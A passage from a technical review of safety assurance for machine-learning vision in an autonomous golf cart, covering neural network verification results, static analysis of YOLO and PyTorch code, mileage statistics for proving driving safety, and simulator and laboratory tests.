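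The objection that nobody can predict all future inputs is more serious. A proof about 500 images establishes nothing about image 501 unless it lies in one of the neighbourhoods the proof covers. Testing has the same weakness, and a test covers only a single point rather than a whole neighbourhood. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) acknowledges that designers would ideally want to know about every relevant neighbourhood, while most verifiers check them one by one. It proposes verifying similar neighbourhoods in groups, which may save time but does not establish which ones are relevant.

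A more ambitious approach is to prove robustness for all inputs at once. Katz and colleagues described a way to do this with two copies of the network. For any two inputs within a distance δ of each other, the output scores must differ by no more than ε. The condition applies to scores rather than labels because any classifier that uses more than one label has to switch between them somewhere. Katz and colleagues could prove the condition only for small networks. Even a proof for a large network would not show that its labels were correct.

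Distance also doesn't reliably measure how different images look to people. Bloomfield and colleagues reproduce a set of images that are all equally far from an original, although some look almost unchanged and others are clearly distorted. Adjusting η does not help, because a neighbourhood of any size can contain images that look quite different. This is a strong objection to the claim that a network classifies similar-looking images as people do. It matters less for claims about camera noise, which depend on how the camera alters an image.

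Their last objection is that an attacker who wants a vehicle to miss a stop sign can simply cover the sign instead of computing an invisible change to the image. In the 2019 article, Bloomfield and colleagues added that researchers had found no compelling situation in which an attacker would need the change to be invisible. The objection is a good reason not to treat robustness as proof of security, but it has little bearing on accidental disturbances.

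Bloomfield and colleagues also suspected that classifiers of this kind are inherently fragile and that developers could not simply patch the problem. They cited theoretical work that found that adversarial examples arise naturally from the way ReLU networks divide up high-dimensional space.

### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Verification programs have improved greatly since Reluplex. The best ones now calculate limits on each value in the network and split the problem into cases only where those limits are too loose. For example, suppose a very small network outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 when x lies between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the program first calculates an upper limit of 2, which is too high to prove the claim. It then splits the range at zero. When x is negative the first term is 0, and when x is positive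 the second term is 0, so the output is at most 1 in both cases, which completes the proof. Researchers call this technique bound propagation with branch and bound, and they run it on graphics processors, which can handle many cases at once.

Since 2020 researchers have compared their neural network verification programs in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the next year's results for thirteen programs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track with either a proof or a counterexample. Vibecheck came a close second. Two researchers had produced it in two months using Claude Code,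 an AI programming tool.

The table gives the winner's results on six sets of problems from that competition.

| Problem set | What a proof would show | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | The advice meets a stated requirement | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 | The label survives small changes to selected pixels, or to all of them | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small version of YOLO | At least one detection of the object survives small pixel changes | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
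| Traffic signs | The label survives pixel changes of a given size | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Camera movement | The label survives a tiny movement of the camera | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Generated road images | The estimated distance to a vehicle is close to the true one | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

On ACAS Xu, three programs settled every problem within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. For one of the properties tested, Reluplex had averaged more than two and a half hours per network, on older hardware. Size alone no longer rules out a proof, even for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters (the numerical settings) and takes 150,528 input values.

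The YOLO result is closest to the golf cart, but the competition used a version that the α,β-CROWN team itself proposed. That version replaces most of the original network with a much smaller one and uses images of only 52 by 52 pixels. It covers only whether the network still detects an object after small changes to the image.

The traffic sign networks correctly labelled between 82% and 96% of German test images, but in 36 of the 45 problems the winning program found a change that altered the label. No program proved robustness in any of the 45. These results are consistent with Bloomfield and colleagues' suspicions about fragility, although the set uses only nine images and an unusual type of network that stores most of its parameters as +1 or −1.

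Developers can train networks to be more robust and easier to verify, but this can reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One network, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 of the brightness range, labelled 84% of the images correctly, and for 66% a verifier could also prove that the label was robust. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, labelled 57% correctly, and the verifier could also prove robustness for 35%. A vehicle developer could hardly accept such a loss of accuracy to gain a proof, so the recommendation to design networks that are easier to verify has been difficult to follow.

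The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they catch a false proof mainly when another program finds a counterexample. On 200 problems about small vision transformers, a newer type of image network, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the winner reported 123. No program found a counterexample to any of ACT's proofs, but this does not confirm the extra 77. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that can be checked separately. Until then, a safety case that relies on a verifier needs a side claim that the verifier is sound.

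### Attempts to specify perception

Some researchers have tried to replace pixel changes with physically meaningful ones. In the camera movement problems, an object stays still while the camera shifts or turns, and the set of images comes from a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room. This describes what happens to a camera on a vehicle much better than pixel changes do. However, Ladner and colleagues give examples of movements of 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) and rotations of 0.00025 degrees, which the golf cart would exceed almost immediately.

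Another approach uses a second neural network to generate the images. For road images, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The other network then estimates the distance from the picture. The engineer can specify that the estimate must be close to the original distance. The verifier treats the two networks as one, so the engineer can write the specification in terms of the five input numbers instead of pixels. A similar set of problems involves an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway, with the aircraft's position and heading among the inputs.

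This makes a perception task much more like ACAS Xu, and it is the most promising attempt to close the gap. But the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. To apply it to a real camera, a safety case would need a substitution step, with a side claim that the generated images adequately represent the ones the vehicle will encounter. That side claim brings back much of the original difficulty, because the proof does not cover an unusual pedestrian that the generator never produces.

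Better specification languages also help. Alberti and colleagues criticise the competition's original language because it cannot express properties that involve several networks. Their CAISAR platform lets users specify, for example, that two networks must give nearly the same output for every valid input, and it translates such specifications for existing verifiers. In 2026 the competition introduced its own more expressive language.

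CAISAR also addresses what its developers call the embedding gap, where the verifier checks something slightly different from what the user specified. For example, ordinary software often rescales an image before the network receives it, and a proof that ignores this step may not apply to the system in use. A proof about the network also does not rule out faults in the code that runs it. However, none of these languages defines what a pedestrian is.

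The computing gap has therefore narrowed far more than the specification gap. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) still describes local robustness as the specification in most existing verification work. Progress is clearest where the inputs are physical quantities, as Bloomfield and colleagues expected. The 2026 competition included 50 problems on adaptive cruise control, one of the golf cart's two functions. The winner settled all of them, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples.

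For obstacle detection, the other function, there is still no specification of what a person on a real road looks like to a camera. The developer of such a cart would have to support claims about detection mainly with tests, or design the vehicle to depend less on detection.

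## Bugs in the vision software around the neural network

Evidence about a neural network is useful only if the software around it loads the right numerical settings and does the arithmetic correctly. On the golf cart, ordinary code also had to read the camera, prepare each image and pass YOLO's results to the speed control.

A fault in that code can be hard to notice. Suppose a loop reads past the end of an array. In conventional software, an engineer can usually see what the array is for and work out what the wrong value will affect. In a neural network program, the value may be one of millions that the program multiplies and adds. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that whether it matters depends on how sensitive the network is to it. If a calculation produces a number too large or too small for the computer to store, some connections in the network may end up multiplied by zero, but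 the program would still output boxes and labels that looked normal.

Bloomfield and colleagues cite research on a robotics system in which a "Not a Number" value could cause uncontrolled acceleration. Computers produce this value for undefined calculations, such as zero divided by zero.

Engineers have used static analysis to find faults of this kind in safety-critical software for decades. The fourth TIGARS note examined whether it would also work on vision software.

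### The YOLO study

Bloomfield and colleagues chose YOLO because its source code was public and because Witz and Nagoya University had used it in an early prototype of the cart's speed control. They ran the code through Polyspace Bug Finder, a commercial tool that many developers of high-integrity software use. It looks for likely bugs and checks code against the MISRA guidelines, which are rules for writing C in critical systems.

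The analysis covered the core C and C++ code, including the program that loads a trained network and applies it to an image, and the libraries for training, image handling and matrix calculations. A vehicle would not normally run the training code, but a fault there could affect the settings the vehicle uses. The team also included third-party code for NVIDIA graphics processors and for reading a webcam, to look for conflicts between parts of the program running at the same time.

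| Finding | Possible effect, according to Bloomfield and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses in file access and data buffers | An attacker could reach system files or overwrite memory |
| Files left open and memory never released | Unpredictable behaviour, crashes or corrupted data |
| Many unchecked calls to free(), which releases memory | The network could load wrong but plausible settings |
| Possible divisions by zero in the training code | A crash, if the system trained while in use |
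| Violations of MISRA rule 21.17 | YOLO could crash or fail to start if a configuration file was corrupt |
| Violations of MISRA rule 21.18 | Memory leaks, making YOLO less reliable |
| Conflicting access to a shared image buffer | A corrupted display, or missed, mislabelled or imaginary objects |

Both MISRA rules concern C's standard functions for handling text and blocks of memory. Rule 21.17 forbids using the text functions in a way that reads or writes outside the data they receive, according to *MISRA C:2012 Rule 21.17*, a page by MathWorks, the company that makes Polyspace. Rule 21.18 requires the size given to such a function to be no larger than the data. MathWorks describes the danger as reading or writing out of bounds. A memory leak is a different fault, in which a program fails to release memory it has finished with. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore seem to have misdescribed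 the second violation, and perhaps understated it. An out-of-bounds write can change neighbouring data while YOLO keeps running, whereas a leak may eventually crash it.

### From a code fault to a driving hazard

The unchecked calls to free() could create a hazard by corrupting the network's settings. A C program calls free() to give back memory it no longer needs. If that memory still holds some of the network's settings, another part of the program may receive it and write its own data there, so YOLO then runs with some wrong settings. Wildly wrong settings would probably produce nonsense that somebody would notice, but with slightly wrong ones YOLO may recognise most vehicles and miss, say, dark ones at a distance. Outside the camera's blind spot, the cart used the LiDAR distance to a vehicle only once YOLO had detected it, so if YOLO missed a vehicle, the cart might keep its speed for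 too long.

The image buffer conflict came from demonstration code that displays live webcam pictures while YOLO processes them. If one part of the program writes a new picture while another is still reading the old one, YOLO may receive the top of one picture and the bottom of the next. A pedestrian close to the cart moves noticeably between pictures, so the head and legs may not line up, and YOLO may miss the person. One bad picture matters little if the control software waits for consistent results from several pictures. But if the camera and display both run at steady rates, the conflict could recur at the same point in successive pictures. Bloomfield and colleagues also say that the danger may depend on repeated identical failures, and that the software making the driving decisions would have to allow for them.

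For the faults behind the MISRA violations, they suggest that the surrounding system check whether YOLO is still running and switch to a safe state if it has stopped. This check would catch a crash but would miss both of the faults above, because YOLO keeps producing results in each case.

These could lead to a hazard, but the study was preliminary, and Bloomfield and colleagues did not show that any fault had changed a classification. They describe many of the errors as "potential" and don't report how many of each they found. They planned a structured walkthrough of the code next, to identify which functions in training and classification the bugs affected. They also wanted further work on whether mathematical bugs in the training code had altered the trained network.

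Later work on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, suggests why the walkthrough mattered. In *Rise From The Ashes*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the Clang Static Analyzer, a general tool for C and C++, on PyTorch's code. They checked all 218 of its alarms by hand and found that every one was false. Many concerned situations that the rest of the library prevents. Polyspace is a different tool and YOLO a much smaller program, so Polyspace's alarms about YOLO may have been more accurate, but a list of potential errors isn't enough to tell.

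Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that traditional static analysis still applies to the software around a neural network and could strengthen an assurance case. The study supports the first claim, since Polyspace could analyse the code and its results pointed to changes that could make the code more robust without altering what it does. The study left open whether those changes would have made the cart safer.

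### Why Python is harder to analyse

YOLO suited Polyspace because it was written in C. Much machine-learning software uses Python, including the interfaces of the PyTorch and TensorFlow libraries. Bloomfield and colleagues note that Python itself prevents the overflow errors they were looking for in C. However, PyTorch does its heavy calculation in C++ and CUDA, a language for graphics processors, so memory and arithmetic faults can still occur in that code.

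Python adds its own difficulties because it is dynamically typed. In C, the programmer declares whether a variable holds a whole number, a fraction or something else, and the compiler uses that information. In Python, the same name can refer to a number and later to a piece of text.

Fromherz, Ouadjaout and Miné (2018), in *Static Value Analysis of Python Programs by Abstract Interpretation*, show how much this complicates even a plus sign. To evaluate a + b, Python first looks for an addition method on a. If there is none, or if it can't handle b, Python may try one on b. The result may be a sum, two pieces of text joined together, the output of library code, or an error. An analysis tool must therefore work out every type a and b might have to determine which code runs next. Those types depend on code that ran earlier, where the tool faces the same problem.

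Some mistakes in machine-learning code also trigger no error message. A greyscale image 640 pixels wide and 480 high contains 307,200 numbers. If a programmer swaps the two dimensions when arranging the numbers into a grid, Python accepts it because the total is still right, but the picture is scrambled. Dolby, Shinnar and colleagues (2018), in *Ariadne*, warn that because machine learning is statistical, code with subtle errors may run and give results that look plausible but are meaningless.

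Python allows programmers to add type hints but does not enforce them at run time. Bloomfield and colleagues thought it unlikely that machine-learning developers would restrict themselves to a typed subset of the language. They recommended research into new analysis methods for Python. Until suitable tools existed, they said, organisations should consider rewriting deployed safety-critical software in a language they could verify.

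### Python analysis tools in 2019

In the 2019 article, Bloomfield and colleagues stated that "no static analysis techniques or tools exist" for Python code. This was wrong, since at least three research tools had appeared the year before.

ETH Zurich describes Nagini as an automatic verifier for statically typed Python programs. The programmer writes down what each function requires and guarantees, and Nagini tries to prove that the code complies. Its developers tried it on real code, including part of an implementation of the SCION internet architecture. Fromherz and colleagues built an analyser that needs no type hints and can infer the possible values of variables and detect uncaught errors. Dolby and colleagues built Ariadne specifically for machine learning. It tracks the shapes of tensors, the grids of numbers that machine learning programs work with, through Python code that uses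 TensorFlow.

None of these tools could have checked a vehicle's vision software. Nagini needed type hints and written contracts, which existing machine-learning code generally lacked. Fromherz and colleagues said that their prototype supported too little of Python's standard library for realistic programs. Ariadne covered only four TensorFlow functions. *ShapeFlow*, a 2020 paper on a rival tool, concluded that programmers could not use Ariadne for most nontrivial TensorFlow code.

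The 2020 TIGARS note is milder in one place, calling such techniques for Python "almost non-existent", which fairly describes what a vehicle developer could use. But later in the same passage it repeats that no methods exist beyond simple linters, which check for style problems and common slips.

### Finding bugs in machine-learning libraries

The Python gap soon applied to YOLO too, because a later version, YOLOv7, runs on Python and PyTorch. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed YOLOv7 in *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* (2023). The company lists the review under Heidy Khlaaf, who had co-written the TIGARS note.

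By then, reviewers could run general static analysis tools on Python, and Trail of Bits used two, Semgrep and CodeQL. Semgrep, with rules written for machine-learning code, found one security issue and several quality problems, while CodeQL found only quality problems. The whole review found twelve security issues, so the reviewers probably found most of them by reading the code and through other checks. The code had no unit tests, and Trail of Bits judged it unsuitable for mission-critical use but stressed that its developers had written it as an academic prototype.

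Following the advice to move deployed software out of Python can introduce a new, silent fault. YOLOv7 converts its trained network into another format by tracing, which means running the network on a sample input and recording the operations. If the program chooses between two branches depending on the input, the recording contains only the branch that the sample took. The reviewers produced an input for which the original and converted networks gave different outputs.

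Such faults are common in PyTorch's compiler, which converts networks into faster code. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 296 problems that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority in the year to April 2025. In 57 of them, or 19%, a compiled network gave wrong outputs without a crash or warning. This is much stronger evidence that ordinary code can change a network's results than the YOLO study provided, but it does not show how often the changes would matter on a road.

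Li and colleagues tried five existing testing tools on known bugs of this kind, and together the tools detected only about a third of them. The group's own tool uses a language model to modify existing tests so that they resemble the conditions behind past bugs. It found 23 new bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed.

Yang and colleagues also use language models, but do not run the code. Their tool, PHOENIX, first summarises 40 past PyTorch fixes and 16 general types of security weakness. For each summary, it retrieves related code and describes how a tensor's properties, such as its shape, pass between Python, C++ and CUDA. A language model then looks for places where code in one layer depends on a property that another layer does not ensure. PHOENIX raised 36 alarms, and Yang and colleagues judged 31 to be real bugs. PyTorch's maintainers had confirmed 26 of these and accepted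 20 fixes. Bandit, a conventional Python security tool, raised 172 alarms and found one real bug.

One of the bugs was in code that helps calculate how training should adjust a network. To find the data for a sample, the code multiplied height, width and number of channels but left out depth. With a depth of 4, it would start reading the second sample a quarter of the way into the first. Training could continue with wrong numbers, much as Bloomfield and colleagues had feared. The operation handles three-dimensional data, so a detector for ordinary photographs would not normally use it.

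PHOENIX cannot show that the remaining code is free of bugs. PHOENIX missed 19 bugs found by two tools that test PyTorch by running generated programs, though it also found 30 that those tools missed. A developer would need both approaches, and neither gives an estimate of how many bugs are left.

Checking for simpler mistakes has become routine. PyTorch now uses Pyrefly to check types across its core code. Pyrefly also has an experimental feature, described in *Tensor Shapes*, that tracks tensor shapes through PyTorch and two other libraries. Ariadne attempted something similar in 2018.

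### Proofs about Python code

Verification tools for Python have also improved. Nagini is still being developed and runs on recent versions of Python. The 2026 paper *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* describes prompts that have a language model turn a plain-language requirement into a Nagini contract, write Python code to meet it, and repair the code using Nagini's error messages. The model also checks whether the contract matches the requirement, but an error in this review could result in code that is provably correct for the wrong task.

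Other tools translate existing Python into languages designed for proof. *PastaLean* (Gupta, Markopoulos and Gadgil, 2026) uses fixed rules to translate Python into Lean, a language whose checker confirms each step of a proof. It handled more than 92% of the programs in each of three collections of programming exercises. However, it does not support super(), a Python feature that PyTorch networks normally use during setup. It also replaces the computer's limited-precision numbers with exact real numbers in the version of a program it prepares for proof, so a proof would not cover overflow or rounding.

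*VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (Lwin, 2026) deals with code closer to machine-learning software in use. Developers write contracts as comments in Python code, and VeriPy proves them in Lean or in Dafny, another verification language. Lwin verified 25 selected pieces of code from seven projects, including PyTorch. The PyTorch example, which checks for overlaps when a tensor is split into pieces, has 94 lines of Python. Verifying it took 18 lines of contract, 27 of hints and another 357 of supporting proof in Dafny, or 1,759 in Lean.

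AI can do some of this work. Lwin had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, write proofs for modified versions of small Python functions. It succeeded in 14 of 24 attempts with the old version's proof and 10 of 24 without it. The difference disappeared on the relevant functions when Lwin gave the model the same library information in both cases.

The proofs still depend on VeriPy translating Python correctly, which nobody has proved for the whole tool. An audit also found that a supporting proof could introduce a false assumption, from which anything can be proved, and VeriPy would still report the contract as proved. Lwin has since blocked this.

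A vehicle developer could reasonably use such tools for small, well-defined parts of a vision program, such as the code that rescales an image or discards duplicate detections. Verifying all of PyTorch is a much larger task, because a single operation may pass through Python, C++ and CUDA.

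## Testing the golf cart in a laboratory and a simulator

That leaves tests as the main evidence that the golf cart would detect people on a real road. In the fifth TIGARS note, Bloomfield and colleagues used a calculation from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, to support their earlier doubts about relying on road trials. The project team then tried two cheaper methods, running the cart on rollers in a laboratory and its software in a simulator.

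### How far a vehicle would have to drive

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles a self-driving vehicle would have to drive to show that it was at least as safe as a human driver. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013.

Suppose the chance of a death is p in every mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the tester needs this chance to be no more than 5%, so that a vehicle with rate p would have revealed itself 95 times out of 100. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

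n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

At the American rate, n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

This distance is a minimum, because a death during the test would increase it. Completing it would also show only that the vehicle is no worse than the benchmark. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a vehicle with a true fatality rate 20% below the human rate would need to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Testing for less serious events takes far less driving. For reported injuries, which occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, the failure-free distance is only 3.9 million miles.

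Bloomfield and colleagues quote RAND's conclusion but put human drivers' death rate at 2 to 3 per billion miles, roughly a quarter of the American figure. At that rate, the required failure-free distance is 1 to 1.5 billion miles. They give no source for the rate, which may be British or may count only deaths of people in cars. Kalra and Paddock counted deaths involving all motor vehicles and point out that excluding motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate, would lower the benchmark and lengthen the test.

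*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two car-industry estimates for assuming that crash numbers follow a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. RAND's figure of 275 million miles does not depend on that assumption, and its figure of 11 billion would involve about 99 deaths, enough to make the assumption reasonable. The assumption fails for much safer vehicles. For a vehicle 80% safer than human drivers, RAND's formula gives about 177 million miles, which is less than a vehicle with no deaths at all would need.

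Evidence from before the road test can shorten it. Suppose engineers are already 90% sure that the vehicle's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human one. To be cautious, they assume that if they are wrong, the rate is only just above the human one, where it is hardest to detect. They start with odds of 9 to 1 and need 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Each mile without a death improves the odds slightly, and the odds reach 19 to 1 after about 69 million miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calls this method conservative Bayesian inference and compares the 69 million miles with RAND's 275 million. Once deaths have occurred, the method can require more driving than RAND's, because it avoids hidden optimistic assumptions.

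Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) say in their templates for Dstl that this could make testing feasible where confidence is already high. But the initial 90% confidence needs supporting evidence, and the evidence about the golf cart's network was much too weak.

### What driverless fleets have shown

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities.

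| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The first row is based on few events. Waymo's percentages imply about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, but so large a difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

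Waymo's total mileage is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's figure applies to a record with no deaths and to a benchmark for all American roads. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report incidents that a human driver would never mention to the police, such as scraping the underside of a car while turning into a car park. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company published enough mileage data.

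IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. No company reported a fatal crash in those years. The study is not fully independent, since Waymo supplied the mileage, and Teoh and colleagues admit that their judgements about the crashes were subjective. They also consider reading every description unsustainable as fleets grow.

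Together these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets they use. The results don't cover motorways, which both comparisons exclude, or snow, which the cities in Waymo's data rarely have.

Waymo also combines results from many software releases. Bloomfield and colleagues insist in the templates that test miles count towards a reliability claim only if the software stays the same. They doubt that results from one version of a neural network can support claims about the next, because nobody can explain well enough how the networks work. That seems too strict for a fleet of this size. If many successive releases have low crash rates, the record is at least some evidence that the company's approval process works, which is how Waymo uses it.

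A developer without a driverless fleet can count disengagements, which are more common than crashes. A disengagement happens when a human driver takes over or the system gives up control, and California requires companies to report them. In 2019 the company with the lowest rate had 76 per million miles. However, the reports do not record the type of road, and companies differ in which disengagements they report. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that a driver may take over less often simply because they have grown used to the car.

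Even this is too much driving for a prototype. A single golf cart running day and night at 20 km/h would take about 36 years to cover the 3.9 million miles needed for injuries alone.

### Four kinds of test

Bloomfield and colleagues compare four kinds of test, which they group under the heading of simulation and dynamic testing.

| Kind of test | What it can show | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
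| Fully virtual: the software runs on a computer with stored or generated input | How the software responds to many situations, including accidents, with every step recorded | Images and sensor models may be unrealistic, and it needs a powerful computer |
| Hardware in the loop: the real equipment runs in an artificial setting | Whether the software works on the equipment it will use | Much of the input is still artificial, and the vehicle may not really move |
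| Controlled trial, such as on a test track | How the vehicle responds to real input, including events nobody planned | Engineers find it harder to repeat a test or trace a fault |
| Trial on public roads | How the vehicle behaves in ordinary traffic | Engineers do not control the conditions, and other people are at risk |

A developer would probably use several of these as a vehicle matures, and gather more evidence where the risk is greater. Bloomfield and colleagues add that it would not be responsible to start on public roads without some assurance that the vehicle is reasonably safe. Simulation therefore has a role even for a company that could afford to drive all the test miles on real roads.

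The project tried the first two kinds early in the cart's development. The team wanted to find out whether existing test methods worked for a system with machine learning, and how much a simulated environment differed from a real one. It took the normal test cases from the cart's design specification, and the cases for failures, performance limits and misuse from an earlier safety analysis.

### The ViViD simulator

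ViViD ("Virtualized Verification into automatic Driving") generated a typical road and sent simulated sensor data to the cart's software. The team could add vehicles and pedestrians or introduce faults into the data.

The simulated LiDAR ran too slowly at full detail, so the team used only the part of its view within 15 degrees either side of straight ahead. This brought its speed close to that of the real system, and Bloomfield and colleagues say it made no difference to the cases they ran. The narrower view would matter in other cases, because five metres in front of the sensor it extends only 1.3 metres to each side and would miss a pedestrian waiting two metres from the centre of the cart's path.

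Timing was a more serious problem. Even a very powerful computer could process only about 57 seconds of data in a minute, so the simulation fell about three seconds further behind every minute. A cart at 20 km/h travels nearly 17 metres in three seconds. The team tried to match the timestamps of the LiDAR and object-detection data to whichever was slower, but this only partly helped.

The timing also varied from one run to the next, so the tests were not repeatable, although repeatability is supposed to be an advantage of simulation. This particularly affects regression testing, in which engineers repeat old tests after changing the software to check that they have not broken anything. If the cart stops half a metre later than before, the cause may be the software change or a late image from the simulator. Bloomfield and colleagues thought that only a simulator with strict real-time execution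 would solve this, which was impractical with off-the-shelf software.

### The cart on rollers

For the laboratory tests, the team placed the real cart on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the vehicle stays in place. A printed panel in front of the cart represented a person or a car. The cart's documentation did not fully describe its electrical connections, so the team worked out some of the wiring by trial and error.

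The first test had no obstacle. The cart accelerated to its target speed and held it, as it should.

In the tests with a car in front, YOLO often labelled the panel on which the car was printed "bed", apparently because the car had a wide white border. It also identified some laboratory equipment as a "fridge". It detected the car so rarely that Bloomfield and colleagues describe the vehicle experiments as "almost impossible" in that room.

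They suggest printing the car against a road background or removing the blank border. Another option is to exclude "bed" from the possible answers, since YOLO often ranked "car" second or third. This would make the test run better but would adapt the cart's software to a fault in the test. The laboratory result does not show that YOLO would miss a real car, because real cars do not have white borders.

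The room was too small for the tests as specified, so the team reduced the cart's speed and distance thresholds in proportion. This affected the cart's response times in ways that needed more analysis. The vision sensors' distance readings also varied widely at these shorter distances, although they had been fairly accurate at the distances originally specified.

Proportional scaling is risky because the braking part of the stopping distance falls with the square of the speed. With the illustrative figures given earlier for the braking system, a vehicle at 20 km/h stops in about 5.5 metres. At half the speed it needs only 1.8 metres, about a third of the distance. A cart with half the speed and half the gap therefore has an easier task than the real cart.

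The tests found a weakness in the cart's design. Even when an object stayed at a fixed, safe distance, the cart sometimes registered it as too close for a moment and sent a brake command. After a single command, the cart had to stop completely before it could accelerate again, so one bad reading could halt it. The documentation did not mention this.

The proposed fix was to brake only after several consecutive commands to stop. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second and one in a thousand gives a false alarm. The cart would stop needlessly about every 100 seconds. Requiring three alarms in a row would almost eliminate these stops if the errors were independent, but errors in successive pictures of the same object probably aren't. Waiting for three alarms would also delay a necessary stop by 0.2 seconds, during which a cart moving at 20 km/h travels 1.1 metres.

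The most worrying result concerned the camera's blind spot, where the cart depended on its LiDAR. The LiDAR sometimes failed to detect an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly. When the team moved the obstacle to where the LiDAR could detect it, the cart braked, but the recorded data showed that it should have stopped much earlier. Bloomfield and colleagues had not found the cause when they wrote the note.

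### Why a passed test was weak evidence

The problems with vehicle detection, restarting after a brake command and the blind spot did not appear in the ViViD simulator. Tests there had concentrated on the control software, on the assumption that the bought-in equipment behaved as expected. The cart could therefore have passed those tests and still braked too late for something in its blind spot.

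Many of the faults were in the simulator, the room or the equipment rather than in the machine learning. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that even when a test gives the expected result, "it is not clear if we can trust" it.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence makes the weakness easier to find. A simulator log can support the claim that the simulated cart stopped in time. Concluding that the real cart would also stop requires a substitution step, with a side claim that the simulator and the road are equivalent in every respect that affects stopping. The late images and idealised sensors were good reasons to doubt that side claim. The "bed" result shows that a failed test can be just as hard to interpret.

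The study is less informative about machine learning. One of its aims was to find out how testing machine learning systems differs from testing conventional ones, but most of the faults could have occurred with any automated vehicle. The "bed" label is an exception, since a white border would not have affected a sensor that only measured distance. Bloomfield and colleagues also don't report how many tests they ran or how often YOLO detected the car. A better-equipped laboratory would have avoided some of the difficulties. Still, the results show that a developer has to test the test equipment as well as the vehicle.

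### Establishing confidence in a simulator

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that developers state what each kind of test is for and justify its use. Developers should also establish how far they can trust the simulator, including its software quality and how closely its sensor data matches reality. If they adjust the vehicle to suit the test, as the project did with speeds and distances, they have to explain why the results still apply. They should look for findings they did not plan for, such as the cart's undocumented full stop.

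This advice is sound but leaves open how much confidence is enough. The 2021 templates make it more specific by treating flaws in the test equipment, the test process and the realism of the simulation as defeaters that a case has to address. Their suggested responses include checking the test method independently, using simulators with different levels of detail, introducing faults based on known incidents, and calculating early in a project how much test data the safety target will require.

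Some regulators now ask for evidence about the simulator too. Under the European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, a manufacturer that relies on simulation has to show its tools are credible. The assessment covers what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its models and code are sound, how competently people use it, and whether it suits the vehicle's operating conditions. The manufacturer has to compare simulated results with physical tests.

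For the golf cart, this would have meant driving towards a real car on a test track, recreating the approach in ViViD, and comparing the distances and braking times. The team would also have had to place obstacles in the blind spot and check that the simulated LiDAR missed the same ones as the real LiDAR.

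## Safety monitors, diverse components and the effects of retraining

Neither proofs nor tests could show that the golf cart's neural network would reliably find people on a real road, but a developer can design the vehicle so that its safety depends less on the network. In the sixth TIGARS note and the 2021 templates, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend using safety monitors and diversity to do this. Both are well established. For example, nuclear power plants have separate protection systems, and most financial trading venues have processes to prevent extreme price movements.

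### How a safety monitor works

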